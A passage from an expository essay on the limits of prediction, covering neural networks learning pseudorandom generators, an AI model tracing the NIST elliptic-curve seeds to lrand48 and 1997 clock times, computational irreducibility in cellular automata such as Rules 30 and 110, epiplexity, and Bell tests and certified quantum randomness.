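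When every sequence used the same modulus (the number the rule divides by), the networks learned to predict generators with moduli as large as 2³², or about 4 billion. When the modulus was also new, they succeeded up to 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. Accuracy on this second task jumped once a network had at least three layers.

The researchers also looked inside the networks. When the modulus was new, a network first estimated it from the numbers it had seen, then used the modulus's prime factors to make predictions. This exploits a weakness in the generator. If the modulus is a power of two, the last binary digit of the output repeats at least every 2 steps, the last two digits at least every 4, and so on, so the final digits are much easier to predict than the whole number.

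Permuted congruential generators, or PCGs, hide this weakness by scrambling the digits and discarding some before each output. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found that transformers with up to 50 million adjustable parameters could predict these too, for moduli up to 2²². They succeeded even when each output was cut to a single bit. For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, they learned only if training included examples with smaller moduli.

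The largest generator tested had a modulus of 2²², which allows only about 4 million hidden states, whereas the PCG that the Python library NumPy uses by default has 2¹²⁸. The amount of output a network needed before it could predict well grew with the square root of the modulus. If that trend continued, the NumPy version would need 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion, times as much output as the largest one tested.

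Mathematicians had already done far better by studying the rule. Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020), in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, recovered the hidden state of the full-sized NumPy version from 512 bytes of output, using at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The networks' success is impressive because they were not given the rule. But so far they have succeeded only on generators that were not designed to be secure, which is little evidence about the ones cryptographers trust.

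### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

In October 2026 an AI model found the source of some numbers that had looked patternless for 25 years. Much of the web's security relies on a set of elliptic curves that the US standards agency, NIST, adopted in 2000. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives their equation as

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

NIST derived the constant b in each curve by putting a published 160-bit seed through a standard scrambling function. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found one that led to a curve with a secret weakness. Cook points out that they had some reason to be suspicious, since the agency had put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a pseudorandom generator.

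According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation anyone had for the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He remembered making them by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he didn't remember the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for finding them. It was $12,288, or three times that if the winners gave it to charity, according to Robinson (2026) in *A Good Day for Cryptography*.

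Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude solved the puzzle in under half an hour. The model set the joke aside and tested whether the NSA had used an ordinary 1990s generator. It compared the published seeds with 34 combinations of such generators. In several seeds, the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which had about a 1 in 5,810 chance of being a coincidence. This pointed to lrand48, a generator from a standard family of functions in the C programming language.

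The whole family uses a linear congruential generator, the same type as the one at the start of this section, with larger numbers:

x′ = 25,214,903,917x + 11 mod 2⁴⁸

The most widely used curves have seeds built one byte at a time, so each step reveals only 8 of the 48 bits in the hidden number. But the 20 bytes in a seed are more than enough to determine that number. The model found it with *lattice reduction*, which uses the linear rule to find a number consistent with all the bytes without trying all 2⁴⁸ possibilities. It then ran the generator backward to its starting value, which was the time on a computer's clock.

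The model recovered ten starting times, all between May 1997 and April 1998. A random 32-bit clock value could fall anywhere from 1970 to 2106, and about 1 in 68 would fall in 1997 or 1998, so ten in a row can't be a coincidence. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing a separate program that reproduces the seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

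This makes a planted weakness very unlikely. There are about 63 million seconds in two years, so choosing the starting time would have given the NSA about 26 bits of freedom. Valsorda generously adds 4 more for a choice among the first 16 suitable candidates, which gives "barely 30 bits". A method two cryptographers described in 2017 for planting a weakness would have needed 70 bits.

The program produces about twice as many suitable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda has found no good reason why the NSA skipped the others. Even someone who had known the program and the starting time in 1997 could only have guessed which suitable seeds would end up in the standard. Infobae reports that the source of the seed for another curve, B-163, is still unknown.

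The seeds looked patternless to people, but they had a short explanation consisting of a common program, a time and a position in a list. People had been looking for a sentence, which no amount of computing would have found because there wasn't one. Once someone suspects this program, finding the time doesn't require a superintelligence. An ordinary computer can try every second of 1997 and 1998, with 10,000 candidates for each, in about 10¹³ steps, which takes a few hours.

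Cook warns against concluding that language models threaten encryption. The search took a lot of brute force and some cleverness about what to try, which is different from finding a weakness in a cipher. The seeds weren't protecting anything either, since NIST had printed them in the standard.

The NSA's method was also easy to reverse because the generator was linear and its seed came from a clock. Either weakness alone would have been enough. If the NSA had used a strong generator but still seeded it from the clock, someone who guessed which generator it was could have tried all 63 million possible clock times. With a strong generator and a random 256-bit seed, neither approach would have worked, and the model would have needed a shortcut that nobody is known to have found.

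## Cellular automata that may have no shortcut

Someone predicting a *cellular automaton* can know both its rule and its complete starting state, whereas someone predicting a pseudorandom generator doesn't know the seed. The predictor can therefore calculate any later state by applying the rule one step at a time, and a cleverer predictor can do better only by finding a way to skip steps.

The simplest kind, an *elementary* cellular automaton, is a row of cells that are each black (1) or white (0). All the cells update together, and a cell's new color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule lists the new color for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule is named by reading its list as a binary number. For example, 01011010 is 90 in binary, so that rule is called Rule 90.

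| Left, center and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New center cell, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New center cell, Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New center cell, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### A million updates or two cells

Rule 90 turns a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black. This operation is called *exclusive-or* and written ⊕, so 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 but 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Let x₀ be a cell's starting value, x₁ the value one place to its right, and x₋₁ the value one place to its left. After one step the cell is x₋₁ ⊕ x₁. After two steps it is

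(x₋₂ ⊕ x₀) ⊕ (x₀ ⊕ x₂) = x₋₂ ⊕ x₂

because the two copies of x₀ cancel. Two steps of Rule 90 therefore have the same effect as one step with neighbors twice as far away. The same cancellation works for two double steps, which gives x₋₄ ⊕ x₄ after four steps, and so on. After ten doublings, or 1,024 steps, the cell is the exclusive-or of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

Running the rule step by step takes 1,024² updates, or about a million, to find this one cell. The shortcut takes only a look at two starting cells. Other numbers of steps take slightly more work. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, a sum of six powers of two, a cell after 1,000 steps is the exclusive-or of 2⁶ = 64 starting cells.

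### Rule 30 and its prize money

Under Rule 30, a cell's new value is its left neighbor ⊕ (itself or its right neighbor). If the three cells from left to right are p, q and r, this equals p + q + r + qr modulo 2. The product qr prevents the cancellation that gives Rule 90 its shortcuts. Without that term, the rule would be Rule 150, which has similar shortcuts, as Wolfram (2019) points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*.

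Under Rule 30, a row with a single black cell grows into a triangle. The column that starts at that cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is black. Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. Running the rule takes on the order of n² operations.

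The third question is whether a shortcut exists. Suppose someone wants the value of the center cell after 10¹³⁰ steps. If finding it takes about 10¹³⁰ operations, no computer could do it, since Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed only 10¹²⁰ operations so far. If there were a formula that needed only the digits of the step number, a laptop could use it at once, because 10¹³⁰ has 432 binary digits.

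Nobody appears to have answered any of the three questions. MathWorld's *Rule 30* entry, which cites work from August 2026, lists the prizes but mentions no solution. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) confirms that the first question was still open in September. The questions may be answered soon, since Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that people have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since then.

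Researchers have made some progress on the first question. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating. Condrey has now proved that no column can settle on one color forever if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. If a column stayed black, the formula for Rule 30 would force the column to its left to stay white. But a column can stay white forever only if there are infinitely many black cells to its left, which never happens when the starting row has finitely many. The proof doesn't cover columns that end up alternating between black and white or repeating any longer pattern.

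Wolfram's evidence on the other questions comes from running the rule. In the first billion steps, 500,025,038 of the center cells were black. A billion fair coin flips would be at least that far from an even split about one time in nine, so the count is no reason to suspect a bias. Wolfram also tried many statistical tests and a neural network, and found no regularity to exploit. These results don't rule out a regularity that appears later, since Wolfram also found a four-color automaton whose center column looks random for 251 steps and then stays the same color for at least a million more.

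Rule 30 is easier to analyze when the starting row is random. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if a fair coin decides each starting cell, every later cell has a 50% chance of being black. The paper's proof relies on a false lemma, that the exclusive-or of a fair coin with anything is fair. The exclusive-or of a coin with itself is always 0. The conclusion is still right, because flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell always flips that later cell. As the paper says, the result implies nothing about the column that grows from a single black cell.

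Parts of Rule 30's triangle have shortcuts. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studies the diagonals parallel to the triangle's edges. The eighth diagonal in from the right edge repeats every 32 steps, so to find its cell after a trillion steps, we only need the remainder when a trillion is divided by 32. Nersissian proved that the repeating patterns get longer without limit toward the middle. The diagonal 100 places in takes at least 51 steps to repeat. The center column crosses a new diagonal at every step, so the repetition of any one diagonal isn't enough to predict it.

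### What counts as a shortcut

Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method can find its state after n steps with much less work than running all n steps. The word "much" is necessary because a look-up table can save some work. The state of a block of 8 cells after 8 steps depends only on the current states of the block and the 8 cells on each side, so a table with 2²⁴ (about 17 million) entries can list every possible result. Each look-up then replaces 64 single-cell updates.

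This makes the calculation faster by a fixed factor, whereas the Rule 90 shortcut saves a larger share of the work as n grows. A precise definition of irreducibility must therefore specify how fast the work grows. We could call Rule 30 irreducible if every program that finds the nth center cell needs at least on the order of n operations. Wolfram's third question is whether this is true. He admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that the question could use another power of n below 2.

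Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible in this sense. Proofs that a calculation must take a long time are rare, and according to Wolfram, most show little more than that a program needs time to read its input.

More is known about Rule 110. Matthew Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) shows how to make it run any computer program. The program and its data go into the starting row as a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side. In the original version, the automaton seemed to need exponentially more steps than the program. Neary and Woods found a much faster version, and in *P-completeness of cellular automaton Rule 110* (2006) they proved that predicting Rule 110 is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly.

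Finding the state of one Rule 110 cell after t steps is in P, because running the rule takes about t² cell updates. The problem is also *P-complete*, because a simple procedure can turn every other problem in P into a question about the state of a Rule 110 cell.

This matters most for parallel computers. With enough processors, a computer could update a whole row at once, so t steps would take time proportional to t. For Rule 90, it could compute a cell's state after t steps in about log₂ t rounds by combining at most about t starting cells in pairs. For 1,024 cells, that takes 10 rounds. If any method this fast existed for Rule 110, every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel solution. Most computer scientists doubt that, but nobody has proved it impossible.

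So a superintelligence probably couldn't jump far ahead in Rule 110 just by adding processors, at least not for every starting row. It might still find a method that needs t^1.5 operations instead of t². P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting rows, such as those Cook designed to run programs, and a typical row may be easier. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far when it infers from these results that anyone predicting Rule 110 must simulate each step in sequence. The table with 17 million entries already skips seven of every eight rows.

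### Questions with no time limit

Some questions about Rule 110's whole future are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Because Rule 110 can run any program, asking whether a certain pattern will ever appear can amount to asking whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that correctly for every program. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an example in which the starting row has fixed repeating patterns on the left and right, and only the middle can vary. No algorithm can determine for every choice of middle whether a particular moving pattern, which Cook labels F, will ever appear.

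A superintelligence can't overcome this limit by being faster. Neither can an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, if "unlimited" means any finite number of steps. Unlike the practical meaning of P-completeness, this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

Anyone with enough time can still find out whether F appears in the first million steps by running the rule. Running it for long enough will also reveal F if it ever appears. For rows where F never appears, the predictor may not know when to stop waiting, though it may still find a proof that F never appears. Condrey's theorem, for example, answers a question about the infinite future of Rule 30 for infinitely many starting rows, without anyone having to run them.

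Undecidability also requires an unlimited row. A ring of n cells has only 2ⁿ possible states and must eventually repeat, so running it long enough answers every question about its future. Wolfram found that Rule 30's repeating cycle on small rings is roughly 2^(0.63n) steps long. If that trend continues, a ring of 300 cells would take about 10⁵⁷ steps to repeat. Questions about such a ring are decidable, but answering them by running it until it repeats would take impractically long.

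### Predicting blocks instead of cells

A predictor might not need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, argue that a system can be irreducible in detail and still have a coarse-grained version that is easy to predict. They describe their full method in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

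They divide the row into blocks of N cells and give each block a label, which discards some of the detail. The row of labels is useful only if it follows a rule of its own. If A is the original automaton, B the coarse one and P the labeling, then for every starting row a,

P(a after N steps of A) = P(a) after one step of B

To test a labeling, they worked out what happens to every possible set of three neighboring blocks. A labeling fails if two sets have the same three labels but lead to different labels for the middle block. With blocks of four cells and two labels, there are 2¹⁶ − 2 = 65,534 labelings, leaving out the two that give every block the same label. They tried all of these, and used a quicker search for larger blocks and more labels.

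Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of these that swap left with right, black with white, or both. The researchers don't know whether these rules have no coarse version or just need larger blocks, but they suspect the latter.

One of their successes is Rule 146, whose cells look random. It turns a cell black when the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111. They used blocks of three cells and labeled a block black only if all three cells were. The labels then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbors were black. This works because under Rule 146 three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, which can come only from seven, and so on. A predictor can therefore tell whether three neighboring cells will all be black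 after t steps by checking whether the 2t + 3 starting cells centered on them are all black, without simulating the steps in between.

This prediction is exact, but it gives very little information when the starting row is random. After 30 steps, a given block is black only if 63 consecutive starting cells were black. The chance of that is about one in 10¹⁹, so the forecast is almost always "white", and it doesn't show which of the seven other patterns the block contains.

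The coarse version of Rule 110 keeps even less information. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. If we label a block of five cells black when it contains 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white from the first step on. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this trivial, but it is their only elementary example that goes from a rule proved irreducible to a predictable one. They count a rule as irreducible if it is undecidable, which is easier to prove than the lack of a fast method. They also found less drastic coarse versions. With blocks of 12 cells, they could merge away 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns without losing anything that matters in the long run, but what remains is as complicated as before.

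Coarse-graining can give more useful information about simpler rules. Rule 184 is a model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Labeling each pair of cells by the number of cars in it gives a three-color automaton that shows empty road, moving traffic and jams. So a coarse description can be both predictable and interesting, but Israeli and Goldenfeld's results don't show that irreducible systems usually have one. Their search also accepts only labelings that work perfectly for every starting row, a standard that the temperature of a gas would not meet.

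### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues pair their time-bounded entropy, the uncertainty that remains on a limited computing budget, with *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with that budget can learn. Let X be the data and T the number of steps allowed. Among all programs that can give probabilities for X within T steps, the best program P* is the one that makes

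length of P + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

as small as possible. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity and the second the time-bounded entropy.

If 1,000 digits alternate between 0 and 1 and a coin decides which comes first, a short program can predict every digit except the first, so the epiplexity is low and the entropy is 1 bit. For 1,000 coin tosses, the best program is also short, because it can only give each digit a 50% chance, but the entropy is 1,000 bits. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has nearly the same epiplexity and entropy as the coin tosses for an observer who can't search for the seed. Data has high epiplexity only if a long program saves more bits in describing the data than it takes to write the program.

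Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate both quantities from how the networks' errors fall during training. If the errors never fall, or fall at once to their final level, a network has learned little. A long, steady decline suggests it has learned a lot.

They gave networks random rows of 64 cells and trained them to predict each row after 48 steps:

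| Rule | Network's progress | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Learned quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | As high as possible | Close to zero |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbor, so an even number of steps just shifts the row. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, which a network can gradually learn to recognize.

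Finzi and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the output of Rule 30 as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation. Running the rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 updates, which a laptop can do in microseconds with a program a few lines long. By their own definition, the time-bounded entropy is therefore almost zero for an observer that can run a few thousand steps per row. The experiment shows how unpredictable Rule 30 is for a network that has to give its answer directly. In another test, a network learned to predict 8 steps of Rule 30 as well as possible, but it did worse at working out the starting row from the final one.

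Hiding some of the starting cells makes the task harder. The researchers ran Rule 30 for 4 steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the network, which had to work them out from the part of the final row it had already seen. Training compute grew exponentially with h, as we'd expect if the network was in effect trying all 2ʰ possibilities (1,024 for 10 hidden cells). When h was small enough for the network to succeed, its epiplexity rose, because it had learned a method of inference that the program generating the data never used.

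### Gliders

John Conway's Game of Life shows most clearly why a limited observer might learn more than an unlimited one. It is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, where each cell has eight neighbors. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One arrangement of five live cells, the *glider*, reappears every four steps one cell farther along a diagonal.

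Running the rule for 3,600 steps on a board 1,000 cells wide and 1,000 high takes 3.6 billion cell updates. An observer limited to a million updates can't run it that far, but if they recognize a glider with nothing in its way, they can predict that it will be 900 cells farther along the diagonal. To predict a busier board, they must also learn about blocks that stay still, patterns that blink, "guns" that fire gliders, and what happens when any of these collide.

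An observer with enough compute needs none of this, because a few lines of code that run the rule will predict every cell. The limited observer's program is longer and contains more knowledge about the board, even though its predictions are worse. Finzi and colleagues use this difference to define emergence. They call a system emergent if strong and weak observers learn roughly the same amount from a single step, but the weak observer has to learn more and more to predict many steps as the system grows. They use the Game of Life as an illustration, but they didn't run an experiment on it and haven't proved that it meets the definition.

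Finzi and colleagues' experimental evidence comes from Rule 54, where they compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased, apparently because it learned about more kinds of moving pattern. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They think this network had learned to run the rule.

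Epiplexity has weaknesses as a measure. Of the two ways to estimate it, the one that needs less compute is not rigorous and usually gives a figure several times higher than the other. The proof that epiplexity can grow without limit as data get longer assumes that one-way functions exist, and it guarantees only logarithmic growth. The paper that introduced epiplexity also points out that a high value doesn't mean the structure is useful for any particular purpose.

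A catalog of gliders and collisions can also fail to predict a board's future. Like Rule 110, the Game of Life can run any computer program, so someone could design a board whose future depends on a long calculation. Recognizing every glider on such a board would not reveal how the calculation ends.

A superintelligence could simulate, step by step, many boards that people can predict only by studying gliders. But doubling a board's width, its height and the number of steps multiplies the work by eight, so a computer a million times faster could handle a board only 100 times as wide and high for 100 times as many steps. On larger boards, the superintelligence would have to study gliders too. Nobody has found a pattern in the center column of Rule 30. A millionfold increase in speed would let the superintelligence run that rule for about 1,000 times as many steps. Beyond that, unless it found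 a shortcut, it could only give each cell in the column a 50% chance of being black.

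## Whether any predictor could beat quantum probabilities

A predictor that gives a cell in Rule 30 a 50% chance of being black doesn't know the cell's color, even though the rule already determines it. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light, also gives probabilities, such as a 50% chance that a photon polarized at 45° will pass through a vertical polarizing filter. Preparing the next photon in exactly the same way doesn't make its behavior any easier to predict.

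In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics leaves something out. If so, each photon might carry a *hidden variable*, an undiscovered property that determines whether it will pass, and the 50% would be like the odds for one of the ten coins behind the screen. Results from single photons can't rule this out, because they would look the same if hidden variables made half the photons pass and the other half stop. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test the idea using pairs of particles.

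### A game that fixed answers can't win

The simplest version of Bell's test is called CHSH, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. We can describe it as a game for two players, Alice and Bob, who sit in separate laboratories and can't communicate. In every round, each player gets a random question, 0 or 1, and answers +1 or −1. They win if their answers match, except that when both questions are 1 they win only if their answers differ.

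Suppose all the answers are fixed before the round starts. Let a₀ and a₁ be Alice's answers to questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ be Bob's. To be sure of winning, they need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which violates the last one. Every plan therefore loses for at least one of the four pairs of questions. Choosing a plan at random each round doesn't help, because the average win rate of several plans can't exceed that of the best one.

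Physicists summarize the results with a number S. For each of the four pairs of questions, they subtract the fraction of losses from the fraction of wins, and then they add the four differences. The best plan wins on three pairs and loses on one, so S = 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

Quantum mechanics allows a higher score. Alice and Bob each receive one photon from an *entangled* pair, measure it with a polarizing filter, and answer +1 if it passes. For a suitable pair, the two results match with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the filters. Alice sets her filter to 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, and Bob sets his to 22.5° or −22.5°. For three of the pairs of questions the filters are 22.5° apart, so the results match 85.4% of the time. When both questions are 1, the filters are 67.5° apart, and the results differ 85.4% of the time. The score is

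S = 4 × (0.854 − 0.146) ≈ 2.83

or exactly 2√2, which is the most that quantum mechanics allows.

If a predictor could always foretell how each photon would respond to either filter setting, its forecasts for each round would be a list of four fixed answers, and such lists cannot give an average score above 2. A score above 2 therefore rules out such a predictor, unless Alice's result depends on Bob's setting (or the reverse), or the settings are linked to the list.

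### Closing the loopholes

Early experiments scored above 2 but left two loopholes. If the laboratories were too close together, a signal could have carried one player's question to the other in time to affect the answer. If the detectors missed many particles, the ones they caught might have been a misleading sample.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They used single electrons in two diamonds 1,280 meters apart at Delft University of Technology. The team chose each question at random and finished each measurement within the 4.27 microseconds light takes to cover that distance. Equipment at a third laboratory signaled when the two electrons had become entangled, and the team counted every signaled round. In 220 hours they completed 245 rounds and scored 2.42.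 Fixed answers would score at least that high no more than 3.9% of the time.

That is fairly weak evidence by itself, but two other teams got the same result with photons within three months, according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016). A later experiment at ETH Zurich removed any doubt about the statistics. It ran more than 1.3 billion rounds in about nine hours, using superconducting circuits at opposite ends of a 30-meter link, and scored 2.271 (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*, 2024).

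### How well anyone could guess

The score also limits predictors that are only right more often than chance. Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009), in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, proved that if a pair of devices scores S, the chance of correctly guessing one player's result is at most

½ × (1 + √(2 − S²/4))

even for someone who knows which question the player received. At S = 2 this is 1, so the answers may all be fixed. At the quantum maximum, where S² = 8, it is ½, and nobody can do better than toss a coin.

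The proof assumes that the devices obey quantum mechanics, that they don't interact during a round, and that the questions are independent of the devices and reach them only when the round begins. It assumes nothing else about how the devices work, so the limit would hold even for a hostile manufacturer who built them.

Pironio and colleagues also derived a weaker limit that doesn't assume quantum mechanics. It requires only that neither player's question can affect the other's result, even in some hidden way. Suppose a fraction p of the rounds use fixed answers and score 2, while the rest score 4, the highest score imaginable. A device that always wins without any hidden influence must give each player a 50–50 result, because predictable results would again amount to a list of fixed answers. The overall score is then S = 2p + 4(1 − p), so p = 2 − S/2. A predictor can be right every time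 in the fixed rounds and half the time in the others, which gives

p + ½(1 − p) = 3/2 − S/4

| Score S | Best possible guess if quantum mechanics is correct | Best possible guess if there are only no hidden influences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.271 (ETH Zurich) | 92% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 83% | 88% |
| 2.83 | 50% | 79% |

The 92% for the Zurich devices is an upper limit, and nobody knows how to get near it. Noise in the equipment lowered the score, and the limit allows for an adversary who understands all of that noise. A better predictor might be able to remove some of it. The remaining uncertainty would remain however much the predictor's computers or instruments improved, as long as the assumptions hold.

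### Colbeck and Renner's chain

The last row of the table leaves a gap. If quantum mechanics is only part of the truth, a deeper theory might let someone guess right 79% of the time where quantum mechanics gives 50%. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argued that this is impossible. (The journal version appeared in 2011.)

Their argument uses many filter settings per player instead of two. Suppose each player has ten, and the 20 angles run from 0° to 85.5° in steps of 4.5°, alternating between Alice and Bob. The two results differ only sin²(4.5°) ≈ 0.6% of the time at neighboring angles, but they match only 0.6% of the time at the two ends, 0° and 85.5°.

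A predictor with a deeper theory might calculate that Alice's photon has a 60% chance of passing at 0°. Bob's result at 4.5° almost always matches hers, so his photon must also have a 60% chance, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Each further 4.5° step, alternating between Alice and Bob up to Bob's photon at 85.5°, can change the chance by at most another 0.6 points. But Bob's result at 85.5° is almost always the opposite of Alice's at 0°, so his chance there must also be within 0.6 points of 40%. These 20 allowances add up to about 12 points, less than the 20-point gap between 60% and 40%, so the 60% figure can't be right.

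With two settings each, the chain is the CHSH game and gives the 79% in the table. With ten settings each, the best possible guess is right about 56% of the time on average. This falls to 50.6% with 100 settings and 50.06% with 1,000. No real experiment can lower the limit all the way to 50%, because imperfect equipment adds errors at every link. The last part of the argument therefore relies on quantum mechanics predicting the correlations correctly.

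Colbeck and Renner extend the result to outcomes that aren't equally likely. If quantum mechanics gives one outcome 75% and the other 25%, an extra measurement can split the first into three outcomes of 25% each, and the argument for equally likely outcomes then applies to all four. This step assumes that quantum mechanics also describes the measuring apparatus, at least briefly. The result covers systems in a *pure* state, for which quantum theory has no more detailed description. It doesn't cover photons whose polarizations were chosen by secret coin tosses, because learning the result of each toss would improve the forecast.

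### The free-choice assumption

Each link in the chain assumes that Bob's chance at 4.5° is the same whether Alice has set her filter to 0° or 9°, even for someone with the extra information. Colbeck and Renner derive this from an assumption about free choice. They call a setting free if it is unrelated to everything except events that a signal from the choice could reach without traveling faster than light.

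Critics object that this assumption is much stronger than it sounds. Ordinarily we would call Alice's choice free if nothing in the past determined it. Colbeck and Renner's version also rules out her choice instantly affecting something far away. Del Santo and Gisin (2026) note in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* that this version excludes hidden-variable theories in which the settings are free in the ordinary sense and nobody can send a message faster than light. They also report a reply to the objection, which is that Bell himself described free variables as having "implications only in their future light cones". Colbeck and Renner concede that someone might reasonably adopt a weaker assumption in a world with a single universal time.

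*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) objects that Colbeck and Renner leave it unclear what counts as an "extension" of quantum theory. Hidden variables might determine every result and yet be beyond anyone's control. The objection seems logically right, but a hidden influence would help a predictor only if someone could detect it. Colbeck and Renner require that the extra information be available to an observer at any time, so their theorem is about usable forecasts and doesn't show that the results are undetermined.

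### Theories in which everything is determined

*Bohmian mechanics*, which David Bohm published in 1952, is a working theory with such variables. Every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion by a deterministic law. When a magnet splits a symmetric beam of atoms in two, atoms that start in the upper half go up and those that start in the lower half go down. The theory allows a score of 2.83 in the CHSH game because Alice's choice of setting instantly affects how Bob's particle moves. Colbeck and Renner therefore say that it violates their free-choice assumption.

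An ideal predictor that knew the wave and every starting position could predict every result. But in 1992 Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì showed that observers within a typical Bohmian universe can't know a particle's position more precisely than the quantum probabilities allow. Measuring the position more sharply also changes the wave, which makes the particle's later motion less certain. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that some particles left over from the early universe might not obey this limit. Such particles would allow better forecasts and faster-than-light messages, but nobody has found any.

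The influence between Bohmian particles has to be instantaneous. Del Santo and Gisin describe a proof that hidden influences traveling at any finite speed could not reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics without letting people send messages faster than light. Nobody has yet run the experiment with three or four particles that would test this directly. Two-particle experiments show that any such influence would have to travel at least about 10,000 times as fast as light.

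*Superdeterminism* keeps influences slower than light but gives up free choice. On this view, events in the distant past determined both the particles' hidden instructions and the experimenters' questions, so that the instructions always suit the questions. No experiment can completely rule this out. But Del Santo and Gisin report that versions of Bell's theorem work even if the questions are only very slightly independent of the particles, so the link between questions and instructions would have to be extremely thorough. In 2018 one team chose its questions using light that had left two quasars billions of years earlier, and the score still exceeded 2. Laplace's intelligence could predict a superdeterministic world, but nobody has used the idea to forecast a measurement better than quantum mechanics does.

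In the *many-worlds* interpretation, the wave that describes the whole universe evolves deterministically and every possible result happens, each in its own branch. Bell's argument doesn't apply, because it assumes that each measurement has a single result. An ideal predictor could say with certainty that after the photon meets the filter, one version of the experimenter will see it pass and another will see it stopped. If the experimenter asks "Which will I see?", no further fact could improve on 50%. The prediction "it will pass" will be right in one branch and wrong in the other. Critics ask what a probability can mean if every possible result happens, and defenders disagree about the answer.

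Other physicists hold that the results are a matter of chance, so experts disagree about whether the limit comes from chance or a lack of information. Either way, a superintelligence could not beat quantum probabilities unless superdeterminism or Valentini's idea leads to a usable method. Chaos can also amplify quantum uncertainty to a visible scale, as on the pinball table.

### Random numbers with a certificate

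Engineers can use this limit to generate numbers with evidence that nobody could have predicted them. In the first demonstration, Pironio and colleagues used two ions in vacuum chambers a meter apart. They recorded 3,016 rounds in about a month, scored 2.414, and certified 42 random bits.

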